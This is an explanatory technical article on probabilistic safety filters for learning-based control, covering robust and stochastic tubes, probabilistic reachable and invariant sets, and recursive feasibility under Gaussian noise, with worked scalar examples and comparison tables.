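# Probabilistic safety certification for learning-based control

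## The problem and the idea of a predictive safety filter

Learning-based control builds a machine's controller from data as well as from an engineer's equations. Such controllers can outperform hand-built ones, but proving that they will keep a machine within its limits is usually hard. Probabilistic safety certification adds a separate component, a safety filter, between the learning algorithm and the machine. The filter checks each action that the algorithm proposes, passes it on if a safe continuation exists, and otherwise replaces it with a nearby action that has one. When random disturbances have no upper bound, no continuation is certain to be safe, so the filter can certify safety only with some probability. The central scheme of this kind is probabilistic model predictive safety certification (PMPSC), which Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues at ETH Zurich set out in *Probabilistic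 model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019). It extends a simpler filter that assumes an exact model of the machine.

### Systems, learners and limits

Control engineers describe a machine by its state, a list of numbers that holds everything about the present that matters for the future. For a car the list might contain position, heading and speed. The input is the list of numbers that the controller may choose, such as acceleration and steering angle. The disturbance covers the remaining influences, for instance wind or a rough road. Time advances in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the dynamics give the next state:

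x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)

Here x is the state, u is the input and w is the disturbance. In a linear system, f(x, u) = Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices. The state must stay in a set X (for example, the car must stay on the road), and the input must stay in a set U (for example, the brakes have a maximum force).

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a tutorial on the field, that a machine that obeys its limits now may be unable to obey them later. For example, a car two metres from a wall at motorway speed is still on the road, but no input will keep it there. A safe set must therefore lie inside X and be invariant, meaning that from each state in the set, some permitted input keeps the next state in the set. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the largest such set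 for a simulated car on a race track. As speed rises, the set excludes more of the track near its edges, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

Reinforcement learning finds a controller by trial and error. The algorithm tries an input, observes the next state and a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing inputs) to increase the total reward. To find better inputs, it has to try some whose effects are still unknown. On a physical machine, a bad trial can destroy the machine.

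A common remedy is to penalize crashes in the reward, but the policy then learns from the penalty only by crashing, and the penalty is weighed against everything else the reward encourages. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) trained four parking policies for a simulated car, one for each parking place, with a collision penalty and 200,000 training steps each. Without a filter, the combined policy hit an obstacle after about five seconds in both illustrated episodes. Other methods limit the expected total of violations, but this is an average, so single runs can still go badly. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without a model of the dynamics.

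Model predictive control (MPC) handles limits directly. At every step, the controller uses a model to plan inputs over the next N steps, called the horizon, that minimize a cost function while keeping all predicted states and inputs within the limits. It applies only the first input, measures the state again and makes a new plan. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used controllers of this type since the 1980s. However, an engineer must write the cost function as a formula and tune it, often at length, whereas a reinforcement learner can work with a reward that can only be measured. Wabersich and colleagues give this as a reason to use MPC only for safety and leave the task to the learner.

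Random disturbances call for one more concept. A chance constraint requires that a limit hold with at least a stated probability. PMPSC uses two of them, for every k:

Pr(x(k) in X) ≥ p_x and Pr(u(k) in U) ≥ p_u

With p_x = 0.98, the state may lie outside X with a probability of up to 2% at each step. This limit applies to each step separately, so the chance of at least one violation over a long run can be much higher. A robust constraint is stricter because it must hold for every disturbance in a known bounded set.

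### The filter when the model is exact

Suppose first that w is always zero and that the engineer knows f exactly. Write x(i|k) and u(i|k) for the state and input that a plan made at step k foresees i steps ahead. At each step the filter receives the measured state x(k) and the learned input u_L(k), which is the action that the learning algorithm proposes. It then searches for the plan that minimises the distance

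‖u_L(k) − u(0|k)‖

subject to four conditions:

- The plan starts from the present: x(0|k) = x(k).
- It follows the dynamics: x(i+1|k) = f(x(i|k), u(i|k)) for i = 0, …, N−1.
- It respects the limits: x(i|k) is in X and u(i|k) is in U for the same i.
- It ends in the terminal set: x(N|k) is in X_f.

The machine receives u(0|k). If some permitted plan begins with the learned input, the smallest distance is zero and the learned input goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the machine receives the closest input that begins a permitted plan. The rest of the plan serves as a backup in case the next learned input is bad.

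The terminal set X_f extends the safety guarantee beyond the planning horizon, because once the system reaches X_f, a known controller κ_f can keep it there without further planning. X_f is a subset of X such that, for any x in X_f, the input κ_f(x) is in U and the next state f(x, κ_f(x)) is again in X_f. For a car, the states in which it stands still on the road form such a set, and κ_f keeps the car stationary.

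For example, a car has position p and speed s, with p(k+1) = p(k) + s(k) and s(k+1) = s(k) + u(k). The input lies between −1 and 1, there is a wall just beyond p = 10, and the terminal set contains all states with s = 0 and p ≤ 10. The car is at p = 3 with speed 3, the horizon is N = 4, and the learner proposes accelerating with u = 1. After a first input u, full braking takes the car to position 12 + 3u at the fourth step, so a plan that stops in time exists only if u ≤ −2/3. The filter therefore applies −2/3. The rest of the plan is −1, −1 and −1/3, which brings the car to rest at exactly p = 10.

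The length of the horizon affects how hard the filter brakes. With N = 3, the plan can end at a standstill only by braking fully from the start, so the filter would have imposed u = −1. A fourth step allows gentler braking, at u = −2/3. More steps would not reduce the braking further, because the wall is then the binding limit. A short horizon makes the filter stricter than the machine requires, but not unsafe.

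What remains to show is that the filter never runs out of plans. Take a plan from step k−1 with inputs u(0|k−1), …, u(N−1|k−1), of which the machine has carried out the first. Since the model is exact and nothing disturbs the machine, the measured state is the predicted one: x(k) = x(1|k−1). Now drop the input already used and add one from the terminal controller at the end:

u(1|k−1), …, u(N−1|k−1), κ_f(x(N|k−1))

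This sequence meets all four conditions at step k. It starts from the measured state and follows the dynamics. Its states up to the old end point satisfied the limits in the previous plan, and the old end point lies in X_f, which is part of X. The added input is in U, and the new end point it leads to is also in X_f. So a solution at one step implies a solution at the next and, by induction, at every later step. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility. In the example, the car arrives at p = 6 with speed 7/3, and the shifted plan is −1, −1, −1/3, 0.

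The shifted plan does not account for the learner's current proposed action, and the filter will often find a better plan. The shifted plan serves only to show that a permitted plan exists at each later step. The argument also requires a permitted plan at the first step, so the engineer must start the machine in a suitable state.

Wang and colleagues divide a safety filter into a monitor that tests the proposed input, a fallback policy and a rule for intervening. The predictive filter uses a single optimisation for all three. Simpler filters let the learner act freely until the state reaches the edge of the safe set, then switch to the fallback policy. This can produce jerky motion if the learner keeps driving towards the edge. Choosing the safe input nearest to the proposed one gives a smaller correction.

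The optimisation contains no term for the task, so its horizon can be short. Wabersich and colleagues illustrate this with driving. Checking that a car can still brake to a low speed takes a brief plan with maximum deceleration, while a comfortable and far-sighted drive takes a much longer plan. The learner may be anything that produces inputs, including a person. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) compares its version of the filter to a driver assistance system that can overrule a student driver.

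In the parking study's 100 simulated scenarios, the filter that Jun and Joa propose had no collisions and reached a parking place in 98 cases with a one-second horizon and 99 with a two-second horizon. A more conventional filter, which followed only the most likely of the four manoeuvres, showed that a filter can be safe and still prevent the task. It stopped in front of the wall in the illustrated episode with a blocked route, and with the two-second horizon it reached no parking place in any of the 50 scenarios of that type. The conditions were also favourable, since the proposed filter plans with the same equations that move the simulated car. Its optimisation has no terminal set, which a heavier vehicle would need, but the model lets the car drop to zero speed in one step of 0.1 seconds, so the car can almost always stop.

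### Bounded disturbances: the robust filter of 2018

The proof of recursive feasibility requires the state to match the prediction made one step earlier, x(k) = x(1|k−1), and with any disturbance it no longer does. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) adapts the proof to linear systems x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k) in which the disturbance w(k) always lies in a known bounded set W. W can also account for model error, so the method applies to a nonlinear system if the difference between its true next state and the linear prediction always lies in W.

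Their method, which comes from an established form of MPC, plans for an imaginary machine without disturbances. Its state is the nominal state z and its input the nominal input v, with z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bv(k). The real machine receives the nominal input plus a correction proportional to its distance from the nominal state:

u(k) = v(k) + K(x(k) − z(k))

The matrix K is the feedback gain. Let e = x − z be the error. Subtracting the nominal dynamics from the real ones gives

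e(k+1) = (A + BK)e(k) + w(k)

This equation does not depend on the planned nominal trajectory. With a suitable K, the factor A + BK shrinks the error at every step, while the disturbance adds to it. If the disturbance is bounded, these two effects balance and there is a bounded robust invariant set Ω, meaning that an error that starts in Ω stays in Ω for every sequence of disturbances from W. Copies of Ω placed around each point of the nominal trajectory form a tube, and if the initial error is in Ω, the real state never leaves the tube.

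Constraint tightening then restricts the nominal state to values z for which the real state z + e is in X for every error e in Ω. It also restricts the nominal input to allow for the correction Ke. At each step, the robust filter minimises the distance between u_L(k) and the input v(0|k) + K(x(k) − z(0|k)) over all nominal plans that satisfy the tightened limits and end in a terminal set that lies within them.

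The filter can also choose the starting point z(0|k), as long as x(k) − z(0|k) lies in Ω. This freedom restores the proof, which for the exact filter required the real state to equal its prediction. After one step the real state will generally differ from the planned z(1|k), but the difference is again in Ω, so the next plan can start from z(1|k). The previous plan, shifted and extended as before, is then a solution at the new step.

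Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal sets that are safe but do not satisfy the invariance condition in the tightened limits. The optimisation can then fail at one step after succeeding at the previous one. If it does, the filter follows the last plan it found, with the correction K, and then switches to the terminal controller. The system stays safe with either kind of terminal set, but one that satisfies the condition removes the need to keep track of the last plan.

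They tested the scheme on a simulated mass on a spring with a damper. The position had to stay between −1 and 1 and the velocity between −0.4 and 1. The filter's model had a 20% error in its physical parameters, and the learned input was a sum of two sine waves meant to produce informative data. Without the filter, the system exceeded a limit within the first few steps. With a filter of horizon 20, it stayed within the limits, and the filter changed the input only when the state came near the edge of the safe set. This is one simulated run of a two-state system, so it illustrates the theorem but adds little evidence. They computed Ω from 600 measurements by a sampling method, so Ω is assured to account for the real disturbances with a probability of 0.97. Even the robust filter's guarantee is therefore statistical when its sets are computed from data.

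### Planning online instead of mapping the safe set

An engineer could compute the safe set once, before the machine runs, and then look up whether a proposed input leads out of it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the standard method for this, works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable. It yields the largest possible safe set, up to numerical error. However, the method stores a value for each point of a grid over the state space, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the computational effort grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a machine with two state variables needs 10,000 values, one with five needs ten billion, and one with six needs a trillion.

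A predictive filter checks one state at a time instead of computing this map, and it counts a state as safe if the optimisation finds a plan from it. Wang and colleagues call such certificates implicit. For six state variables, two inputs and a horizon of 30 steps, the plan has about 240 unknowns, and this count grows in proportion to the number of state variables. If the dynamics and the limits are linear, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly and reliably.

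One drawback of the method is that the machine must solve an optimisation problem within every time step. For nonlinear dynamics this problem is in general non-convex, so a solver may miss a plan that exists. The certified region is also smaller than the largest safe set whenever the horizon is too short or the terminal set is too small, as in the braking car example. For a machine with few states and reliable equations, the map may well be the better choice. Planning online makes the most sense when there are many states, or when new data keep changing the model and each change would require a new map.

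### A scalar example with Gaussian noise

The robust filter requires a bounded disturbance. The most common model of noise, the Gaussian distribution, has no bound: large values are rare, but every size is possible. A system with a single state is enough to see the consequences:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

The noise w is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, independent from step to step. The constraint is |x| ≤ 1, the input has no limit, and the feedback gain is K = −0.5. Since A = B = 1, the error obeys

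e(k+1) = 0.5 e(k) + w(k)

The feedback halves the error at every step and the noise adds to it. A robust tube needs a bounded set that the error never leaves, and no such set exists when the noise is Gaussian. Let r be the largest size of error in any given bounded set. From any error in the set, the feedback leaves a remainder of at most 0.5r, so a disturbance larger than 1.5r in size pushes the next error beyond r. Gaussian noise produces such a disturbance with the same positive probability at every step, so over an unlimited time the error leaves the set with probability one. Changing the gain does not help, because even K = −1, which cancels the old error completely, leaves e(k+1) = w(k), which is still unbounded.

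The safety requirement is a problem as well as the tube. The best any controller can do is choose u(k) = −x(k), which makes the next state equal to the noise. The state then leaves the interval whenever |w| exceeds 1, which is ten standard deviations and has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ per step. Wabersich and colleagues observe that a robust safety requirement can be ill-posed under Gaussian noise, and this one is, because no controller can guarantee |x| ≤ 1 forever. Engineers would not worry about a probability this small, but a robust method cannot allow for it. The method needs a bound on the noise, which the engineer has to invent because Gaussian noise has none.

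Designers usually invent a bound by truncating the noise, for example at three standard deviations, and proceed as if |w| ≤ 0.3. A robust invariant interval of radius r must then satisfy 0.5r + 0.3 ≤ r, so the smallest possible radius is 0.6. The tube takes up 0.6 on each side, which tightens the constraint on the nominal state to |z| ≤ 0.4.

With these sets, suppose the state is 0.5 and the learner proposes u_L = 0.4, which would move the state to 0.9 before noise. The robust filter can choose the nominal start z(0|k) = −0.1, so that the error is 0.6, and the nominal input 0.5, which takes the nominal state to its limit of 0.4. The applied input is then 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, half of what the learner proposed. The next state is 0.7 before noise, which leaves exactly enough margin for the assumed bound |w| ≤ 0.3 to keep the state from exceeding 1.

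The bound is false, however. A Gaussian variable falls outside three standard deviations with probability 0.0027. Over 60 steps, the length of a training episode in the car simulation of Wabersich and colleagues, the probability that at least one disturbance breaks the bound is 1 − 0.9973⁶⁰, or about 15%. Over 600 steps it is about 80%. A wider truncation lowers the figure but enlarges the tube, whose radius is always twice the assumed bound:

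| Truncation (standard deviations) | Assumed bound on noise | Tube radius | Limit on nominal state | Probability of a larger disturbance within 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.003% |

At five standard deviations, the tube fills the whole permitted interval, so the nominal state must stay at zero. Beyond that, the filter can find no feasible plan.

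The 15% is the probability that the proof's assumption fails, which differs from the probability of a violation. If the state and nominal state are both at zero, a disturbance of 0.35 breaks the assumed bound but leaves the state at 0.35, far from any limit. If the learner always pushes outwards, however, the filter holds the state at 0.7 before noise at every step, and every disturbance above 0.3 causes a violation. This happens with probability 0.00135 per step, or about 8% over 60 steps. The truncation alone does not give either of these figures, because it limits each disturbance, while the safety requirement applies to the state. A certificate for Gaussian noise needs a set that contains the accumulated error with a stated probability.

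## Sets that contain the error with a stated probability

In the scalar example, some bounded intervals contain the error at any given step with high probability, but none contains it forever. To base a certificate on such an interval, an engineer has to specify where the error may start and from which step the probability applies. Kofman, De Doná and Seron (2012) gave two definitions that specify both in *Probabilistic set invariance and ultimate boundedness*, to handle Gaussian and other unbounded noise. Hewing and Zeilinger (2018) used a third in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets*, which Wabersich and colleagues adopted for PMPSC.

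### Three definitions

The error follows e(k+1) = A_K e(k) + w(k), where A_K stands for A + BK and the gain K again shrinks the error. For a set S and a probability level p:

- S is a probabilistic reachable set (PRS) if an error that starts at zero lies in S with probability at least p at every step.
- S is a probabilistic invariant set if an error that starts anywhere in S lies in S with probability at least p at every later step.
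- S is a probabilistic ultimate bound if, for any starting point at all, there is a time T after which the error lies in S with probability at least p at every step. T may depend on the starting point.

In all three, the probability applies to each step separately. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger note in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) that sets containing the error at all steps jointly would be much more restrictive.

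A probabilistic invariant set that contains zero is also a PRS, because zero is then one of the permitted starting points. The reverse does not hold, since a PRS can be too small to be invariant. Kofman, De Doná and colleagues (2014) show in *Computation of Continuous-Time Probabilistic Invariant Sets and Ultimate Bounds* that enlarging a probabilistic invariant set that contains zero by any margin, however small, makes it an ultimate bound at the same probability level.

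This form of probabilistic invariance requires discrete time. If the set is large enough, the feedback pulls an error at the edge inwards by more than the noise is likely to push it outwards in one step. This fails in continuous time because white noise outweighs the feedback just after the start, however large the set is. Kofman and colleagues therefore require the error to start in a smaller copy γS of the set S, with γ below one. The sets they compute grow without limit as γ approaches one.

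### From the covariance to an ellipsoid

The standard computation of a PRS needs only the covariance matrix Σ_w of the noise, provided that the noise has mean zero and is independent from step to step. Let Σ(k) be the covariance of the error at step k. The error starts at zero, so Σ(0) = 0. Because w(k) is independent of e(k), the two contributions to the next error simply add:

Σ(k+1) = A_K Σ(k) A_Kᵀ + Σ_w

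The covariance grows from step to step and approaches a limit Σ, which solves

Σ = A_K Σ A_Kᵀ + Σ_w

This is a discrete-time Lyapunov equation. It is linear in the entries of Σ, and standard software solves it directly. The candidate set is the ellipsoid of all errors e with

eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e ≤ c

The left side is a squared distance from zero, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlation between the state variables. The remaining step is to choose c large enough for the level p.

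If the engineer knows only the covariance of the noise, Chebyshev's inequality gives c. Fiacchini and Alamo (2020), in *Probabilistic reachable and invariant sets for linear systems with correlated disturbance*, include a short proof. With n state variables, the mean of the squared distance is

E[eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e] = trace(Σ⁻¹ Σ(k)) ≤ trace(Σ⁻¹ Σ) = n

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean at most n exceeds c with probability at most n/c. Setting n/c = 1 − p gives c = n/(1 − p).

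If the noise is Gaussian, so is the error, and c can be much smaller. Once the covariance has reached its limit, the squared distance is the sum of the squares of n independent standard normal variables. It therefore has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, and c is its p-quantile.

In the scalar example, A_K = 0.5 and Σ_w = 0.01. The Lyapunov equation becomes Σ = 0.25Σ + 0.01, so Σ is about 0.0133 and the standard deviation of the error is about 0.115. At the 98% level, the chi-squared quantile is 5.41, and the PRS has radius √5.41 × 0.115, or about 0.27. Chebyshev's inequality gives c = 1/0.02 = 50 and a radius of about 0.82. The nominal state may then move between −0.73 and 0.73 in the Gaussian case, but only between −0.18 and 0.18 with Chebyshev's inequality. Most of this extra restriction is unnecessary if the noise is Gaussian, because the error would then leave the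 Chebyshev interval with a probability of about 1.5 in a trillion per step.

The PRS of radius 0.27 is not invariant. An error that starts at its edge has a mean of 0.134 after one step, and noise above 0.134 takes it outside. The probability of this is about 9%, over the permitted 2%. For an interval of radius r to be invariant, an error that starts at r must stay inside with probability 98% after one step. The feedback halves the error to 0.5r, so the noise must stay below 0.5r. A Gaussian variable stays below 2.05 standard deviations with probability 98%, so 0.5r = 0.205 and r is about 0.41. The condition is easier to meet at later steps, because the feedback keeps halving the effect of the starting point.

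An ultimate bound can be almost as small as the PRS, but the error takes time to reach it. If the bound has a radius of 0.28, an error that starts at 1 is inside it with probability 98% from the fifth step on. For an error that starts at 1,000, this holds from the fifteenth step on.

The 2019 text of PMPSC contains two errors, probably misprints, that need correcting before the PRS is implemented. Wabersich and colleagues print the ellipsoid with Σ where it needs Σ⁻¹. In the scalar example, this would give a radius of about 20 instead of 0.27, and the set would shrink as the noise grew. The transposes in their Lyapunov equation are also reversed, which makes no difference for one state variable but generally does for several. Hewing and Zeilinger, whom they cite for the method, have the correct formulas. The results of the car simulation also fit only the correct ellipsoid formula. The limit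 on the car's sideways position shrinks from 1 m to 0.87 m, whereas the printed formula would have left no room with noise that small.

### More states and other shapes

The gap between the two values of c widens with the number of state variables. For the simulated car, which has six, and a level of 98%, Chebyshev's inequality gives c = 6/0.02 = 300, while the chi-squared quantile is about 15. The Chebyshev ellipsoid is therefore about 4.5 times as wide in every direction and has about 8,000 times the volume.

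An ellipsoid can be needlessly conservative even when c is exact, because limits on a machine are often separate intervals for speed, steering angle and so on, and constraint tightening then uses only the width of the set along each axis. Kofman and colleagues use boxes instead. They divide the permitted failure probability 1 − p among the state variables and compute an interval for each from its variance. The probability of leaving the box is at most the sum of these shares, which is 1 − p. For a limit on a single quantity, Hewing and Zeilinger use a set that is unbounded in every other direction.

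The table shows how much a limit on one state variable tightens as a result, in standard deviations of that variable's error, for six states and a level of 98%. The box divides the permitted 2% equally.

| Set | Distribution of the noise | Tightening (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | Known covariance only | 17.3 |
| Ellipsoid | Gaussian | 3.9 |
| Box | Gaussian | 2.9 |
| Interval for this variable alone | Gaussian | 2.3 |

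The first three sets cover all six variables together. The last covers one variable, so it suits a requirement that each limit hold separately with probability 98%, but it does not ensure that all the limits hold together with that probability.

The same applies to the input correction Ke. An engineer can map the ellipsoid for e through K and tighten the input limits by the result, but Hewing and colleagues recommend computing the covariance of Ke, KΣKᵀ, and building a set from that instead. For a machine with six states and two inputs, the set then uses the chi-squared quantile for two degrees of freedom, 7.8, rather than the one for six, 15, which reduces the tightening of the input limits by 28%.

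### When one set covers every step

A PRS has to be valid at every step, but the chi-squared argument above used the limiting covariance, which the error reaches only after many steps. With some kinds of noise, an earlier error can be less likely to lie in a given set than a later one, even though its variance is smaller. Suppose the disturbance in the scalar example is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. After one step, the error is +1 or −1. After two steps, it is ±0.5 or ±1.5, each of the four values with probability one quarter. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 therefore contains the error with probability 50% at the second step but 0% at the first.

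Hewing and Zeilinger prove that this cannot happen if the noise is independent and identically distributed, and unimodal in the sense that its distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions on convex sets symmetric about zero, or a limit of such mixtures. Zero-mean Gaussian noise qualifies, as does any noise with a log-concave density symmetric about zero. Under these conditions, a convex symmetric set that is valid at step n is also valid at step n−1.

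The proof splits the error at step n into the contribution of the first disturbance and that of the remaining n−1 disturbances. The second part has the same distribution as the error at step n−1. Adding an independent random quantity to a unimodal one cannot make it more likely to lie in a convex set centred on zero. So the set is at least as likely to contain the error at step n−1 as the error at step n.

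In the Gaussian version of the example, the probability that the error lies outside the PRS is 0.7% after one step, 1.6% after two and 1.9% after three, rising towards a limit of 2%. A designer can use this slack by tightening the constraints at each step with a separate set, of radius 0.23 for the first step, 0.26 for the second and almost 0.27 from the third on. The gain is small here because the error settles within a few steps, but it would be larger for a machine whose errors build up slowly.

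Chebyshev sets depend only on the covariance, which never shrinks from one step to the next, so the noise does not need to be unimodal. Both arguments require the noise to be independent over time. For correlated noise, Hewing and colleagues fit one ellipsoid around the sets for the individual steps.

### Using robust sets as probabilistic ones

Control engineers have computed robust invariant sets for decades, and much of this work can also be used to find probabilistic invariant sets. *On a Correspondence between Probabilistic and Robust Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* (Hewing, Carron and colleagues, 2018) explains the connection, and Fiacchini and Alamo prove a version that also covers noise correlated in time. The engineer first assumes the noise stays in an ellipsoid W_c, which contains all w with wᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ w ≤ c, and then computes a robust invariant set S for noise in W_c. If c =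 n/(1 − p), S is a probabilistic invariant set at level p for the real, unbounded noise. If the noise is Gaussian, c can again be the chi-squared quantile.

Unlike the truncation that failed in the previous section, the proof allows the noise to leave W_c, as it eventually will. It splits the error into what remains of the starting error, which shrinks as it would without noise, and the noise accumulated since the start. A robust set must be large enough for the worst case, in which all disturbances push in the same direction at full strength. Random disturbances partly cancel, so the accumulated noise lies in this set with probability at least p, even if individual disturbances fall outside W_c.

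In the scalar example, the PRS is smaller than the smallest robust invariant interval. For Gaussian noise at 98%, W_c is the interval from −0.233 to 0.233. In the worst case, the disturbances add up to 0.233 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.465, which is the radius of the robust invariant interval. If the disturbances are independent, their variances add, so the radius of the PRS is only 0.233 × √(1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …) = 0.233 × √(4/3) = 0.27.

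The robust tubes in the table at the end of the previous section therefore give valid probabilistic guarantees. The tube of radius 0.6, based on noise truncated at three standard deviations, contains the error with probability at least 99.73% at each step. This holds even though there is a 15% chance that at least one disturbance exceeds the assumed bound within 60 steps.

Robust invariance for noise in W_c is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, so the sets it gives are larger than they have to be:

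| Set at 98% in the scalar example | Radius | Limit on the nominal state |
|---|---|---|
| PRS, Gaussian | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Smallest invariant interval, Gaussian | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Invariant interval from the correspondence, Gaussian | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| PRS, Chebyshev | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Invariant interval from the correspondence, Chebyshev | 1.41 | none |

Fiacchini and Alamo also propose a second condition, which they describe as less conservative. It uses an ellipsoid eᵀ W⁻¹ e ≤ ρ and a number λ below one such that A_K W A_Kᵀ is at most λW. For Gaussian noise, their formula takes the chi-squared probability at (1 − λ)ρ. The factor should be (1 − √λ)², because ρ is a squared radius and subtracting one ellipsoid from another subtracts the radii, not their squares. In the scalar example at 98%, the printed formula gives a radius of 0.31, but an error that starts at that edge has a 6% probability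 of leaving the interval in one step. The corrected factor gives a radius of 0.54, which is more conservative than the 0.47 from the first condition. Their simulations stayed within the stated probabilities, but they used a covariance bound about 2.5 times the true covariance, which probably hid the problem.

With several state variables, there is usually no exact formula for the smallest robust invariant set. *Robustifying Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems with Chance Constraints* (2024) applies the correspondence using a polytope, a set with flat faces. The designer chooses the directions of the faces, and the method then finds the smallest invariant polytope with those face directions. More faces give a tighter set but add constraints to the computation.

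### Sets from simulated errors

When the noise has no convenient formula, or the engineer has only recordings of it, the engineer can use the scenario approach, which builds the set from samples. The engineer simulates many independent errors from sampled noise, chooses a shape such as an interval or an ellipsoid, and computes the smallest set of that shape that contains all the simulated errors. Hewing and Zeilinger used this approach in 2019 to construct reachable sets for stochastic MPC.

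The number of samples determines how far the engineer can trust the set. For a scalar error, the set is the interval whose radius is the largest simulated error. This interval is too small for the 98% level only if every sample fell among the smallest 98% of possible errors. With N independent samples, the probability of this is 0.98ᴺ, which is below 0.1% for 342 samples, whatever the error distribution.

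The set contains a new error with probability 98%, and the engineer can be 99.9% confident of this before drawing the samples. The set is usually larger than necessary. With Gaussian noise, the largest of 342 errors is typically about 0.36, compared with an exact radius of 0.27. Taking more samples and discarding a preset number of the largest errors brings the radius closer to 0.27. Sets with more adjustable parameters, such as ellipsoids in six dimensions, need more samples for the same confidence.

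Other methods use recorded data, even when the machine's equations are unknown. *Probabilistic stabilizability certificates for a class of black-box linear systems* (2021) lists several, including methods that compute polyhedral invariant sets with probabilistic guarantees.

### Sets that allow a choice of input

All the sets so far assume a fixed gain K. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, drop this assumption. They require that, from every state in the set, some policy using permitted inputs keeps the state inside the set for all of the next N steps with at least a stated probability.

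In the scalar example, under the best policy u = −x, an interval of radius 0.23 contains the state with probability 98% at any single step. Keeping the state inside for all 60 steps with the same probability requires a radius of 0.36.

Gao and colleagues compute such a set by working backwards in time. Let V_k(x) be the highest achievable probability of staying in a candidate set Q from step k to step N, given state x at step k. At the last step, V_N(x) is 1 for every x in Q. At each earlier step, V_k(x) is the largest expected value of V_{k+1} at the next state that any permitted input can achieve, counting next states outside Q as zero. The algorithm then removes from Q every state for which V_0 is below the required level. Removing states lowers the probabilities for those that remain, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until every remaining state meets the required level. If there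 are finitely many states, the algorithm always stops.

Gao and colleagues show that any set with a whole-run guarantee over an unlimited horizon contains a robust controlled invariant set, meaning that from each of its states, some input keeps the next state in the set, whatever the disturbance does. The scalar example has no bounded set of this kind, so its bounded sets can have a whole-run guarantee only over a finite number of steps.

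The method applies to nonlinear systems and to state-dependent noise, which the ellipsoids above do not cover. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. With finitely many states and inputs, each round requires a linear program for a finite horizon and a mixed-integer linear program, which is usually much harder to solve, for an infinite one. If the states are continuous, the method first needs a grid to approximate them. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) extends the linear programs to continuous states and inputs, but these programs have infinitely many unknowns and constraints, so in practice they also need a grid or another approximation.

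In Schmid and Lygeros's formulation, the program has one unknown for each state and step, and one constraint for each combination of state, input and step. With 100 grid points per variable and a horizon of 30 steps, a machine with two state variables and one input needs 300,000 unknowns and 30 million constraints. The car, with six states and two inputs, would need 10¹⁶ constraints per step, whereas its Lyapunov equation has 21 unknowns.

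Griffioen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) avoid the grid by using the relation between robust and probabilistic invariance. In *Data-Driven Controlled Invariant Sets for Gaussian Process State Space Models*, they use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, to compute controlled invariant sets and a feedback controller for nonlinear models learned from data.

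## Keeping the safety problem solvable under unbounded noise

A PRS bounds, with a stated probability, how far the true state strays from a plan. But a safety filter replans at every step, and one unusually large disturbance can leave it with no plan that meets the limits. The proofs of recursive feasibility for the exact and robust filters don't cover unbounded noise. PMPSC recovers recursive feasibility by changing where each plan starts.

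### Stochastic tubes

Unlike the robust tube, a stochastic tube contains the true state at each step only with a stated probability. Evaluating such probabilities while the machine runs can take a lot of computation. *Stochastic Tubes in Model Predictive Control With Probabilistic Constraints* (Cannon, Kouvaritakis and colleagues, 2011) avoids this by giving every cross-section of the tube the same shape and varying only its size. One number, the scaling, then gives the tube's size at each predicted step, and a model describes how the scaling changes along the horizon. The engineer can calculate these changes before the machine runs, which leaves little to compute online even for long horizons.

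In the scalar example, the cross-section is an interval and the scaling is its radius. With the 98% radii from the previous section, the nominal state must stay within 0.77 one step ahead, 0.74 two steps ahead and 0.73 from the third step on.

Yan, Goulart and Cannon point out in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* that the 2011 scheme assumes bounded disturbances. A tube can exist without a bound, since these radii are for Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. The difficulty is keeping the problem solvable from one plan to the next.

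### How one disturbance can rule out every plan

MPC controllers commonly start each plan at the measured state, so z(0|k) = x(k). The plan then uses the latest measurement, and the predicted error resets to zero.

Suppose the scalar example also has an input limit, |u| ≤ 0.3. Without one, the filter could return the state to zero in a single step. The filter plans a next state of 0.75, which is within the limit of 0.77, but a disturbance of 0.4 takes the state to 1.15. The strongest permitted correction brings the next state to 0.85 before noise, which is above 0.77, so the optimisation has no solution. Relaxing the computation would not help, because no permitted input can meet the requirement. The next state exceeds 1 with a probability of at least 7% whatever input the filter applies.

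With these limits, a plan exists only if the measured state is within 1.07. If the learner always pushes outwards, the filter holds the state at 0.77 before noise, and any disturbance above 0.3 leaves the filter without a plan. This again has a probability of about 8% over 60 steps.

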